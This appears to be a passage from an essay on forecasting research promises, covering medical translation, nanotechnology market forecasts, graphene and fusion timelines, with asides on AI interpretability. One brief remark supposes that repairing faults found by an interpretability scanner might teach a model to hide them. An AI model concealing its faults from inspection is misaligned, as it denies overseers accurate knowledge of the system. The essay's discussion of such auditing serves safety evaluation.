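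PCSK9 and Casgevy are successes that people remember, so we can't use them to estimate how often such promises succeed. For that we need a list of promises compiled without regard to their outcomes. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) examined 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, in which researchers clearly stated that their finding held promise for a new treatment or a way of preventing disease. It then traced how far each finding had got by October 2002.

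| Stage reached by October 2002 | Findings, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, whose answer is largely no, lists one big success, a class of blood pressure drugs called ACE inhibitors. It also quotes a commentary that says about 100 of the findings reached a clinical trial, but the study itself reports 27, so the commentary's number is wrong or at least counts something else. Some critics of basic research divide the successes by the roughly 25,000 articles the team searched, which makes the success rate look far worse, but nearly all of those articles contained no promise of a treatment.

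About 5% of the promises had therefore led to a licensed treatment after two decades. With only 101 cases, the range from chance alone is roughly 2% to 11%. Some successes also came after the count. Understanding Animal Research, which campaigns for animal research, fairly points out in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics* that regulators later licensed one of the drugs, eflornithine, for sleeping sickness. The count probably didn't miss many others, because findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so afterwards. If no untested findings ever reached a trial, the final share would be at most 27%, even if every tested finding led to a licensed treatment.

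The best predictor of a trial was having an author who worked in industry. Discoveries with such an author were tested about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). *Materializing research promises* (Ioannidis 2004) suggests that companies mostly develop research they have been involved in from the start and rarely pick up universities' independent findings. Companies may also choose to join the projects closest to a product, in which case their involvement would partly reflect good prospects and only partly cause the faster testing. Ioannidis also suggests that the success rate may have been low either because doctors and companies neglected good discoveries or because the discoveries were less mature than their authors believed. More money for clinical trials would help a lot if the problem was neglect, but very little if the discoveries were immature.

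### How long the successes took

In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), the same group, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, traced 32 successful treatments and preventive measures back to their origins. Each had at least one paper from 1990 to 2004 that claimed effectiveness and had collected 1,000 citations. The median time from the substance's first description or patent to the highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years, according to the results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. Patients may have got the treatments earlier or later, because the study measured time to a highly cited paper rather than to routine use.

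Treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller had taken a median of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before researchers in the 1990s credited it with large effects on survival. The team concluded that people should be especially cautious about big new claims for old treatments.

The sample is biased toward treatments for common diseases, which collect citations more easily than treatments for rare ones. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog, notes that bone marrow transplants and the important antibody drugs for cancer are both missing. And because the team started with treatments that had become famous, its figures can't show what share of discoveries succeed. Combining the two studies into "5% succeed, after 24 years" would mix different samples and different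 ways of measuring time.

Many people quote a simpler figure of 17 years for research to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years but measured different parts of the process. One of them came from adding up figures from separate studies, and *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* similarly criticizes how people cite it.

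The length of the delay still greatly affects the value of research. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease returned about 9% a year through better health, assuming a 17-year delay. The return rises to 13% with a 10-year delay and falls to 6% with a 25-year delay.

### Promises about instruments and promises about benefits

In the same lecture, Collins promised a genome sequence and better health for a hypothetical patient named John, but only the sequence arrived on time. Promises about an instrument cover what it will measure, how accurately and at what price, while promises about benefits cover how much it will improve people's lives. The Human Genome Project aimed for 99.99% accuracy, and its cost per letter was easy to calculate. Engineers could improve accuracy and cost without knowing what researchers would learn about disease from the sequence.

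John's health depended on more than sequencing. Suppose that sequencing is certain to work, but that there is only a 50% chance of finding genes with strong effects, a 50% chance that a test for them leads to better treatment, and a 50% chance that someone like John follows the advice. He then has a 12.5% chance of benefiting in this way. That figure is a fair estimate of the chance that the original promise will come true, but it underestimates the total benefit because he might still benefit in a way that nobody planned, as the PCSK9 drugs show.

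Cystic fibrosis shows how long treatment can take to follow the discovery of a gene. Researchers found the gene in 1989. Collins told the Massachusetts doctors about an existing drug that was in trials for the disease, but it never became a standard treatment. The first drug to act on the faulty protein came in 2012 and suited only a few per cent of patients. A combination that could help about 90% of patients followed in 2019, thirty years after the gene was found.

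Amodei's "MRI for AI" combines both kinds of promise. A scanner that finds most of a model's faults would be an instrument. It would make AI safer only if developers could then repair the faults without teaching the model to hide them, and were willing to hold back a model they couldn't repair. A forecaster should estimate the probabilities of the scanner and of safer AI separately, and would usually be more confident about the scanner.

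Even the scanner is harder to deliver than sequencing was. Geneticists knew that the genome had about three billion letters and could check whether they had read one correctly. Interpretability researchers don't agree on how many features a model contains, and they often struggle to tell whether a feature's label is accurate. In that respect, some of their findings may be more like the osteoporosis gene than the genome sequence.

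Interpretability findings will probably be put to use faster than medical ones. Much of the delay between a discovery and a drug comes from safety tests, trials and licensing, whereas researchers can change a model's activations and see the effect the same afternoon. AI companies also do much of the interpretability research themselves, and having an author from industry was the best predictor of success in the 2003 study. These differences could considerably shorten the time it takes to apply a finding, but they wouldn't help if the finding were false.

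## Nanotechnology and the forecast of a trillion-dollar market

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where materials can behave in unusual ways. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme shared among many US agencies, in January 2000, and the government had spent about $40 billion on it by 2023. Its promoters forecast that nanotechnology products would be worth about a trillion dollars a year worldwide by 2015. Although this forecast has a number and a date, and sounds easier to check than anything Collins told the Massachusetts doctors, people disagree about whether it came true, because they disagree about what counts as a nanotechnology product.

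### Where the trillion dollars came from

The figure comes from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) held in September 2000 and was published in an NSF report the following March. Mihail Roco, the NSF engineer who had proposed the Initiative to the White House, co-edited the report. The figure is the sum of estimates for separate industries, the largest of which were about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics and $180 billion for drugs. Roco (2003) explained in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* that the total was based on research that companies in the United States, Japan and Western Europe were already doing.

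The forecast was loosely worded from the beginning. In the body of *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2001), Roco wrote that about $1 trillion of products would be "affected by nanotechnology" in 10 to 15 years, but in the abstract he described this as annual industrial production of more than $1 trillion. Someone who read only the abstract might easily have pictured a huge new industry.

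Roco also forecast that nanotechnology would need 2 million workers, which he calculated by dividing the trillion dollars by an assumed $500,000 a year per worker. Information technology had created 2.5 related jobs for each of its own, and applying the same ratio to nanotechnology brought the total to 7 million. Both job forecasts are derived from the trillion-dollar forecast by adding assumptions.

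Officials had approved a first budget of $464 million for the Initiative two months before the workshop, so the trillion-dollar forecast probably didn't influence the White House's decision to start it. The forecast was more useful for maintaining funding. Roco repeated it in a 2003 paper that also described two bills then before Congress. One authorised $350 million for the NSF's nanotechnology work in 2004, rising to $424 million in 2006. President Bush signed a nanotechnology research act that December, though nobody knows how much the forecast affected the vote.

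Others repeated the number with less care. *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, a 2007 article on the news site Nanowerk, complained that the number turned up in countless business plans and funding applications. The article quotes a paper by the consultancy Cientifica that gives the NSF's jobs forecast as 200 million workers, a hundred times the actual figure. Cientifica's own market forecast for 2015 was $2.95 trillion. Macnaghten's *Researching Technoscientific Concerns In-the-Making* reports that by 2008 another firm, Lux Research, had forecast more than $4 trillion.

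### Counting the drug or the ten cents

In 2014 the NSF announced that the world had reached the target two years early. A Lux survey of industry found that revenue from "nano-enabled" products grew from $339 billion in 2010 to more than $1 trillion in 2013, according to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. The NSF and the Initiative's coordination office had paid for part of the survey. *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) put the figure for 2020 at about $3 trillion.

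These totals include the whole price of each product. Nanowerk quotes Cientifica's example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. The analysts counted the full $100, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. By the same logic, the full price of a car counted if one of its components contained nanoparticles.

Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) welcomed a report that used a much narrower count and forecast sales of only $26 billion in 2015. Nanomaterials would make up $19 billion of that, and tools for working at the nanoscale would make up most of the rest.

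| What is counted | Year | Annual value | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole products affected by nanotechnology | 2015 | $1 trillion | NSF workshop forecast |
| Whole "nano-enabled" products | 2013 | Over $1 trillion | Lux survey |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices | 2015 | $26 billion | Market report's forecast |
| Nanomaterials alone | 2015 | $19 billion | Market report's forecast |

The narrow count understates nanotechnology's economic importance. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* defends the broader kind of estimate. In a computer chip, for example, the raw materials are cheap, and most of the value comes from how finely the manufacturer has patterned them. Ideally, we would measure how much value nanotechnology adds. Suppose a $200 tennis racket contains $2 of carbon nanotubes and would have sold for $180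 without them. The broad count gives $200 and the narrow count gives $2, but the nanotubes added about $20.

There are other reasons to be wary of the broad count. Revenue more than tripled between 2010 and 2013, which is hard to explain by new products alone. Lux had earlier forecast about $1.5 trillion for 2010, so either it was wrong by a factor of more than four or it had changed what it was counting. The jobs figures aren't an independent check, because Roco calculated the 2013 figure of 2.38 million workers by dividing that year's revenue by the same $500,000 per worker.

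The official definition of nanotechnology requires both small size and "unique phenomena" that make new applications possible. Roco estimates that about 60% of chip revenue in 2010 came from chips with features under 100 nanometres, but only about 30% came from chips with nanoscale behaviour. Counting by size alone therefore roughly doubled the contribution of chips that year.

The forecast more or less came true as originally worded. "Affected by nanotechnology" was an easy criterion to meet, and ordinary chips met it as they shrank. Anyone who had expected a trillion-dollar industry selling nanomaterials and the tools to make them was probably wrong by a factor of about 40.

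A forecast about interpretability could come true in the same way. MIT Technology Review's entry on interpretability already includes OpenAI's reading of a model's chain of thought, which is a black-box method. If developers routinely run even one or two probes by 2035, someone could truthfully say that interpretability had "contributed to the safety" of nearly every commercial model. A forecaster who wants to know whether interpretability helped should choose a narrower outcome now, such as the number of serious faults that white-box methods found and black-box tests missed.

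### Drexler, Smalley and the machines nobody built

The public first heard of nanotechnology through a much stranger promise, made by the engineer Eric Drexler in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He thought tiny machines might destroy cancer cells in the bloodstream, but he also worried that self-copying machines could get out of control and consume everything, a scenario called "grey goo".

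Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were impossible. He was also an early proponent of the Initiative, according to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved at once in a chemical reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. He said they would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

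In an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, Drexler replied that assemblers didn't need fingers. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, already join molecules in a precise order without gripping each atom. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said he had in mind something closer to a factory, where machinery carries molecules into position. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react the way one wants.

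Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. But ribosomes show only that molecular machines can make some things, and Drexler needed machines that could make nearly everything. Smalley was right that Drexler hadn't shown what chemistry would make this possible. In 2006 an expert committee reviewing the Initiative for Congress concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve. Chemists have since built molecular motors and switches, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for this in 2016, but nobody has built an assembler.

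The National Nanotechnology Initiative's official vision was a "revolution in technology and industry" based on control of matter at the nanoscale. Better catalysts and smaller transistors could satisfy that vision without atom-by-atom manufacturing. Nanowerk points out that the market forecasts left out such manufacturing because nobody could put a price on it. The trillion-dollar figure is therefore not evidence of whether Drexler was right.

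*Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), by the social scientist Cynthia Selin, describes how people came to use the term for nearer-term work so that nanotechnology could begin to deliver. In *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (2007), Sparrow notes that enthusiasts called the technology both revolutionary and a mere extension of what already existed. Calling it revolutionary attracts money, and presenting it as familiar reassures people who worry about "grey goo", or runaway self-replicating machines.

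### Who was willing to give a date

*Time Matters* (Selin, 2006), an earlier study, drew on 17 interviews with people in the field. The director of a Californian nanotechnology programme told Selin that people in politics were "more willing to say when" than scientists, who "know what they don't know". This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, since politicians are a step away from the research.

Selin thought the hostility to Drexler was partly about timing. Drexler was thinking 20 years or more ahead and his colleagues less than five, but his promises affected what the public expected of them. He lost his reputation among nanotechnologists as a result. Scientists who disown an extravagant promise may be doing so to avoid having to keep it, so their rejection is weaker evidence against the promise than it appears.

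Selin also found that people changed their story to suit the audience. An entrepreneur might plan for sudden disruptions when running a company but show investors a smooth upward curve. If sales were poor, managers could say that the product was in the "chasm" between enthusiasts and ordinary customers. For some products this was just an excuse, but Selin's examples of technologies that people then described as stuck in the chasm were voice recognition, the electric car and AI. A forecaster in 2006 who took that explanation as proof of failure would have been wrong about all three.

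Arie Rip, van Lente's colleague, called such stories "folk theories" in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). They are generalisations that people in a field act on without testing them as they would a scientific theory. One was that the public greets every new technology with delight and then turns against it, as supposedly happened with genetically modified crops. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a Soft Machines blog post about Rip's article, reports that he doubted this history. He also thought nanotechnologists overestimated the public's fear of their work. Some of them dreaded a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*.

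Gartner's hype cycle was another of Rip's examples. If researchers believe that recovery always follows disappointment, they may decide that exaggeration is harmless or even necessary. According to Rip, promoters in the United States made bold claims, while those in Europe were more modest and had less to lose if expectations collapsed.

### Graphene

Europeans made bolder claims about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that is extremely strong and conducts electricity very well. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it in Manchester in 2004 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2010. The European Union launched a ten-year, billion-euro graphene "Flagship" project in 2013.

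Researchers had to produce a roadmap to apply for the Flagship money. Alvial-Palavicino describes how they collected expectations from scientists, companies and investors, partly through a website and expert meetings. The roadmap gave each group a role and made the plans look legitimate to funders. *Evolving Patterns of Anticipatory Governance* (Konrad and Alvial Palavicino, 2016) includes technical standards and the Nobel Prize among the things that raised expectations.

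Some argue that graphene had a "hype wave" that moved through science, policy and markets, rather than a single cycle. The difference matters to anyone who judges a field's progress by the excitement around it. The director of Europe's Graphene Flagship told IEEE Spectrum, in *Graphene Has a Place on the Hype Cycle, Says European Flagship Director*, that graphene had probably passed its peak of inflated expectations. But by Roco's count, the annual number of graphene papers kept growing until 2020, when it reached about 38,000. Interpretability could also be fashionable in government after many researchers had lost interest, or the other way round.

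The director hoped that after ten years people would no longer be surprised to hear that something was made of graphene. Manufacturers have put it in sports equipment, coatings and phones, but most people still could not name a product that contains it. Geim rejects the charge that graphene has failed. In Times Higher Education's *Graphene will ‘win another Nobel or two’, says Andre Geim* (2024), he predicts more prizes for research on it. He may be right, but those prizes would be for science, and the Flagship's backers had also promised economic growth.

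### How much credit the Initiative deserves

Nanotechnology did deliver useful things. Roco estimates that new nanostructured catalysts went from nothing in 2000 to about half of their market in 2020, and that nanocomposites' share in aeronautics rose from 5% to 40%. Most new chips have nanoscale features. The Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines carry their genetic instructions into cells inside lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat.

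It is much less clear how many of these things we owe to the Initiative. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades and got below 100 nanometres in about 2003, too soon for a programme that began in 2000 to have made much difference. Scientists were studying liposomes, the forerunners of lipid nanoparticles, in the 1960s, and US regulators approved a liposome-based cancer drug in 1995. Researchers and small companies in Vancouver did much of the later work that the vaccines relied on. The US government nevertheless counted $1.71 billion of COVID money in the Initiative's spending for 2021, which nearly doubled the total.

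Part of the difficulty is that "nanotechnology" was a new name for a lot of existing work. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call it an umbrella term for research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Roco (2003) credited Americans with 56,828 nanotechnology patents between 1976 and 2002, and most of those inventors had finished their work before the Initiative existed.

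The best evidence for the Initiative is Roco's finding that nanotechnology's share of NSF grants rose first, followed by its share of papers and then of patents, as we would expect if the money had caused the research. But he finds the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Chemists who added "nano" to their grant applications and used the word again in the resulting papers would produce the same pattern without doing anything new. The keywords are also broad, since they include most words beginning with "quantum".

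Official reviewers were mostly favourable. By Roco's account, the president's science advisers praised the Initiative's research, education and facilities in 2005, and in 2014 they asked for more work on manufacturing. In 2020 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, highlighted offshoots such as the national programme in quantum computing. Such reviews can show that laboratories opened and students learned useful skills, but they can't easily show what companies would have sold without the Initiative. In an earlier review, the National Academies noted that the number of manufacturing jobs had not changed in 2004, which suggested that companies had moved existing workers onto nano-enabled products.

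The Initiative probably deserves substantial credit for shared laboratories, trained researchers and some of the new materials, a little credit for chips and vaccines, and credit for only a small part of the trillion dollars. These judgments are hard to make more certain because nobody can rerun the years since 2000 without the Initiative. Interpretability researchers can make this kind of comparison by planting the same fault in two copies of a model and giving the tools to only one of two blue teams. If both teams find the fault equally quickly, the tools did not help.

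## Fusion power and measured progress without the promised result

Nuclear fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy when light atomic nuclei merge. The US government has paid for research on controlled fusion since 1951, hoping for electricity from an almost inexhaustible fuel. No fusion plant has sold any electricity, so the promised result has clearly not arrived, whereas people can argue about whether the trillion-dollar nanotechnology market did. Fusion researchers have had a good way to measure their progress since the 1950s, and by that measure they made a great deal of it, but the dates they predicted for fusion power were still wrong by decades.

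### What a reactor has to achieve

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei merge, they produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium carries about a fifth of the energy and can help keep the fuel hot, while the neutron escapes with the rest, which a power plant would use to make steam. But nuclei repel each other, so they merge only if they collide at very high speed, which in practice requires heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and it loses heat very quickly.

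In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a useful reactor would need. Researchers often combine these conditions in the triple product, density times temperature times confinement time. Density is the number of nuclei in a cubic metre. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is equivalent to about 11.6 million degrees. Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nobody replaced it.

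Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that a deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³ to ignite, meaning that it keeps itself hot without outside heating. This minimum applies only at about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees. Breakeven, where fusion releases as much energy as the fuel absorbs, requires about a sixth of that triple product. Both figures are for an idealised, uniform plasma, and real machines need higher values.

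The most successful machines have been tokamaks, doughnut-shaped magnetic containers that Soviet physicists invented. The figures below come from Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

| Tokamak | Year | Temperature (keV) | Density (per m³) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Share of ignition threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
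| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.25 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0007% |
| PLT | 1976 | 1.54 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1% |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4% |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 27% |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 20 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 255% |

Between 1969 and 1995 the triple product rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. The fusion power that researchers could produce in a laboratory grew even faster, increasing 100-million-fold over 20 years according to Nuclear News (2002).

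Extending the triple-product trend in 1995 would have led to a forecast that a tokamak would reach the ignition threshold in about 1998. As of the 2025 update, no tokamak had even beaten TFTR's record. Much of the earlier progress had come from building larger machines, since a larger plasma holds its heat for longer. The trend therefore depended partly on budgets, and no government built the next machine in time to continue it.

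The triple product can also mislead people about how close a machine is to ignition. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for the wrong temperature. An American experiment called MagLIF exceeded 10²¹, which looks better than TFTR's figure, but at 2.6 keV its fuel was too cold to ignite however long it lasted. TFTR was hotter than it needed to be, and its best gain (fusion power divided by the heating power supplied) was only 0.27, while the Joint European Torus in England reached 0.64 in 1997 with a lower triple product. Wurzel and Hsu advise checking the temperature behind any claim about the triple product, and warn that promoters sometimes inflate the figure by using the pulse length in place of the confinement time.

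### Five timetables for five budgets

In July 1976, when Americans were worried about energy supplies, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan gave five timetables, called "Logics", for a demonstration reactor that would lead to commercial plants.

| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
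|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate expansion | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

A slower program would cost less each year but not in total, because the government would have to keep laboratories open for longer. The planners also allowed for uncertainty in the physics. Under Logic III, good results could bring the tokamak reactor forward to 1995, and poor ones could delay it until 2005.

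The planners attached clear conditions to their dates, but this didn't help much. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, reports that the administration chose a slower pace and officials told Congress to expect a demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010. A congressional committee called the delay unacceptable. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target, but it never appropriated the money the law authorised.

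Other official dates had a similar history. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, suggested that researchers could prove fusion scientifically feasible by 1980 with adequate funding. In 1984 the Department of Energy alarmed members of Congress by telling them that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1990 an advisory panel proposed 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant. The department adopted that target but gave it up in 1995, and by 2000 it had no target date.

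### Would the money have been enough?

Many fusion researchers say fusion power is late because nobody funded the plan. Stephen Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning group and later ran an association that promotes fusion, makes this case in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). He compares the planned budgets with the actual ones and points out that the United States built none of the major machines that were supposed to follow TFTR.

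The budget figures support Dean. According to Rowberg's tables, Congress gave magnetic fusion about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998, or roughly 30% of the cost of Logic III. Spending kept up with the slower Logic II until 1980, then fell far behind, and by 1998 the programme received about a seventh of what Logic II required for that year. The planners had said that a programme on a low enough budget might never produce a reactor, so the lack of a reactor doesn't prove them wrong.

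It doesn't prove them right either. The best available evidence is what happened to the large projects that governments did fund. Congress approved one of them, TFTR, in the hope of a first major demonstration of breakeven, and it got about a quarter of the way there. Another was the National Ignition Facility, a multi-billion-dollar laser in California funded mainly by the nuclear weapons programme. Dean wrote in 2004 that it aimed at ignition around 2010, and it achieved ignition in 2022.

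ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, is the largest test. Design work followed a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the partners planned to decide on construction in 1998. That year Congress pulled the United States out, partly because the others were hesitating. The remaining partners still had no site in 2004. The United States had rejoined by 2006, when the partners signed an agreement and expected to start the machine in 2016. In 2016 they postponed the start to 2025, and in 2024 they postponed it to 2034, with deuterium-tritium fuel to follow in 2039. ITER was ten years from starting in 2006, nine in 2016 and ten in 2024, even though its members had committed many billions of euros. Part of the trouble is that members contribute components as well as cash, so factories on three continents have to make parts that fit together.

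Lack of money is therefore a good explanation for why there was no reactor in 1998, but it is weak evidence that full funding would have produced one. Based on these three projects, I think money was necessary, but Logic III's schedule was still too optimistic by a decade or more.

A forecaster could also have estimated the chance of funding. Logic III needed large budgets for 20 years, and Congress was interested mainly because of an energy crisis that might not last five. President Carter signed the 1980 law just as the crisis was ending. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) later explained that its priorities had to change because energy and economic circumstances had changed. Suppose someone in 1976 had given a 10% chance that Congress would fund Logic III to the end, a 50% chance of a reactor by 1998 if it did, and almost no chance otherwise. Their overall forecast would have been about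 5%, although the same beliefs are consistent with "1998, if funded", which sounds far more hopeful.

### Always thirty years away

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) offers a harsher version based on 60 years of listening to briefings. He found that the reactor was always as many years away as the research was old, so after 20 years of research it was 20 years away. This rule of thumb works surprisingly well. In 1976, when the US programme was 25 years old, the reactor was 22 years away under Logic III. In 2000, when the programme was 49 years old, Rowberg mentioned estimates of up to 50 years.

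In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always decades away. They collected statements from 45 publications dated between 1985 and 2022 and fitted a curve to the predictions for a first demonstration plant. The plant was predicted to be 19.3 years away three decades before the review, 28.3 years away two decades before, 27.8 years away one decade before and 17.8 years away at the time of the review. They concluded that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

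These distances correspond to dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. On this reading, the expected date slipped by nearly 30 years and then held steady. That would be a real change, but the data are weak. At least a dozen of the entries repeat some version of the joke. One entry records a prediction of 50 years from a book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. If writers switched from "always 50 years away" to "always 30 years away", the figures would improve without anyone having made a forecast. A straight line through the data shows no statistically significant trend, and only a curve that allows for growing pessimism followed by recovery fits well. Takeda is also chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo.

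The recovery might also reflect a change in mood. Borup and Konrad observe that collapsed expectations can grow again with almost the same content. Fusion boomed in the 1970s and is booming again now.

### The ignition result of December 2022

On 5 December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a small metal cylinder. The light produced X-rays that crushed a capsule of deuterium and tritium inside, and the resulting fusion released 3.15 megajoules. The gain was about 1.5, the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. A National Academies panel had defined ignition in 1997 as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivered, so it was hard to dispute that the laboratory had achieved it. A shot in August 2021 had met a different definition, based on conditions inside the fuel, but its gain was only about 0.7. By April 2025,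 the record gain was 4.13.

The triple product does not track this later progress. The best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones, because a strong burn blows the fuel apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting it for the facility after August 2021 and use gain instead.

But gain at the target leaves out the electricity needed to run the laser. The facility draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the December 2022 shot released about 1% of that as fusion energy. Its designers built it for weapons research and had little reason to make the laser efficient. A power plant would use a more efficient laser, and we can estimate the gain the plant would need by using the efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu consider typical.

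Suppose a laser fusion plant uses 100 units of electricity, and its laser turns 10 of them into light. At a gain of 4.13, the fuel releases about 41 units of fusion energy. Adding the laser's 10 units gives about 51 units of heat. Turbines convert about 40% of this into electricity, so the plant produces about 20 units, 80 fewer than it uses. It would need a gain of 24 to supply itself. At a gain of 100, which is roughly what Wurzel and Hsu think a practical laser plant needs, it would produce 404 units and could sell 304. A tokamak's heating systems waste less electricity, so a gain of about 20 might be enough for a practical plant.

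The plant would also have to do this several times a second, all year, with very cheap capsules. The National Ignition Facility fires at most a few shots a day, and its capsules are precision-made laboratory objects. Its result settled a decades-old scientific question, but most of the work on a laser power plant remains.

### Companies and payment by milestone

Private companies now make many of the boldest promises. *Review of commercial nuclear fusion projects* (2023) attributes much of the renewed interest in fusion to high-temperature superconducting tapes, which engineers can use to make stronger magnets. Stronger magnets can hold a denser plasma, so a tokamak can be smaller and perhaps cheaper and quicker to build. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC with these magnets. It originally aimed to run SPARC in 2025, but Wurzel and Hsu's update lists it for 2027.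 Another company, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028.

Most companies have chosen designs other than the standard tokamak, and their published results are far behind. In the 2025 update the best triple product from a private machine, Tokamak Energy's ST40, is less than 1% of TFTR's. General Fusion compressed a plasma with explosives and made it much denser, but at the point Wurzel and Hsu evaluated, its nuclei had warmed only from 600 to 627 electronvolts, because heat leaked out too fast. Wurzel and Hsu explain that companies accept a worse starting point in the physics because they expect their designs to be cheaper and easier for the public to accept. That is a reasonable bet, but it means that progress on standard tokamaks says little about whether these companies will succeed. (Hsu worked for a US government energy agency in 2021 and for an investment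 firm, Lowercarbon Capital, by 2025, though the data come mostly from journals.)

The US government now pays for some of this work only after companies reach agreed milestones. In 2023 the Department of Energy chose eight companies to share $46 million under a programme modelled on NASA's contracts for private spacecraft. Each company agrees on its milestones with the department in advance, raises its own money to reach them, and is paid once experts confirm that it has. In September 2025 the department awarded Commonwealth $8 million for a successful magnet test.

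Milestone payments address two of the problems the 1976 plan ran into. Congress doesn't have to commit to a 20-year budget, and a company that misses a target can't easily blame the government for not paying. The payments also create a public record of which companies met their targets. But the sums are small next to the billions Commonwealth has raised from investors, and companies naturally propose milestones they expect to reach. SPARC needs a working magnet, but we can infer little from one about the price of fusion electricity.

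### From hot plasma to affordable electricity

The 1976 planners listed 21 things a demonstration reactor would depend on. Only four were physics, such as keeping impurities out of the plasma. The other 17 included materials, tritium supply, maintenance and economics. The triple product measures progress on part of the physics, so it can rise 40,000-fold while most of the other items make little progress.

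A fusion plant would have to make its own tritium, because tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. The plant would do this by surrounding the plasma with lithium, but no experiment has yet done so at the scale a plant would need. The neutrons that make tritium also damage the walls, and robots would have to replace radioactive parts quickly enough to keep the plant running. Rowberg thought solving the engineering problems would probably be as difficult as demonstrating the science. Researchers can't study many of these problems properly until they have a plasma that burns for long periods, so delays in the physics delay the engineering too.

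Some of the remaining steps toward fusion power lie outside the laboratory. The IAEA (2023), the UN's nuclear agency, reported that US regulators would treat fusion plants differently from existing nuclear plants, which gives companies more certainty about what they may build. Fusion must also compete with solar panels, which cost more than a hundred times as much in 1976 as they do now, so a reactor that met its original cost target might still struggle to find customers.

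The triple product is still a useful measure, because Lawson's calculation gave fusion researchers a threshold before any machine came near it. They could see how far they had to go, while interpretability researchers have no comparable threshold.

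## Explainable AI, the earlier promise closest to this one

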